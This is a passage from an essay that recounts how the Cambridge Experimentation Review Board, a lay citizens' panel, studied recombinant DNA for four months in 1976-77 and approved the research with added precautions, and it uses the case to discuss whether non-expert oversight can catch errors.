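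### A lay panel that took months to learn

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could run certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared the work could create dangerous new microbes, while others thought the risk was very small. The council asked the universities to pause the riskier experiments, and the city appointed a citizens' panel, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

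The members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board included a nurse, an engineer and a businessman, but nobody who worked on recombinant DNA. They studied the subject for about four months and questioned scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal safety guidelines, with extra precautions such as monitoring by a city committee. The city council wrote similar conditions into law the following month.

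By the time they decided, the members were no longer in the position of the SmartVault's owner. They had lacked background knowledge that other people could teach them, and the city gave them time to learn it while the experiments waited. Experts on opposing sides helped them find the weak points in each side's case. Few institutions could spend four months on every proposal, but a panel might spend that long once on a whole class of proposals and then set conditions for all of them, as this one did.

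The feared epidemics did not happen, and the federal government relaxed its guidelines within a few years, so the panel was probably right to let the research continue. But one correct approval doesn't show what share of errors the panel would catch. A panel that approved everything would also have let the research continue, without needing four months of study, though it would not have added the extra precautions.
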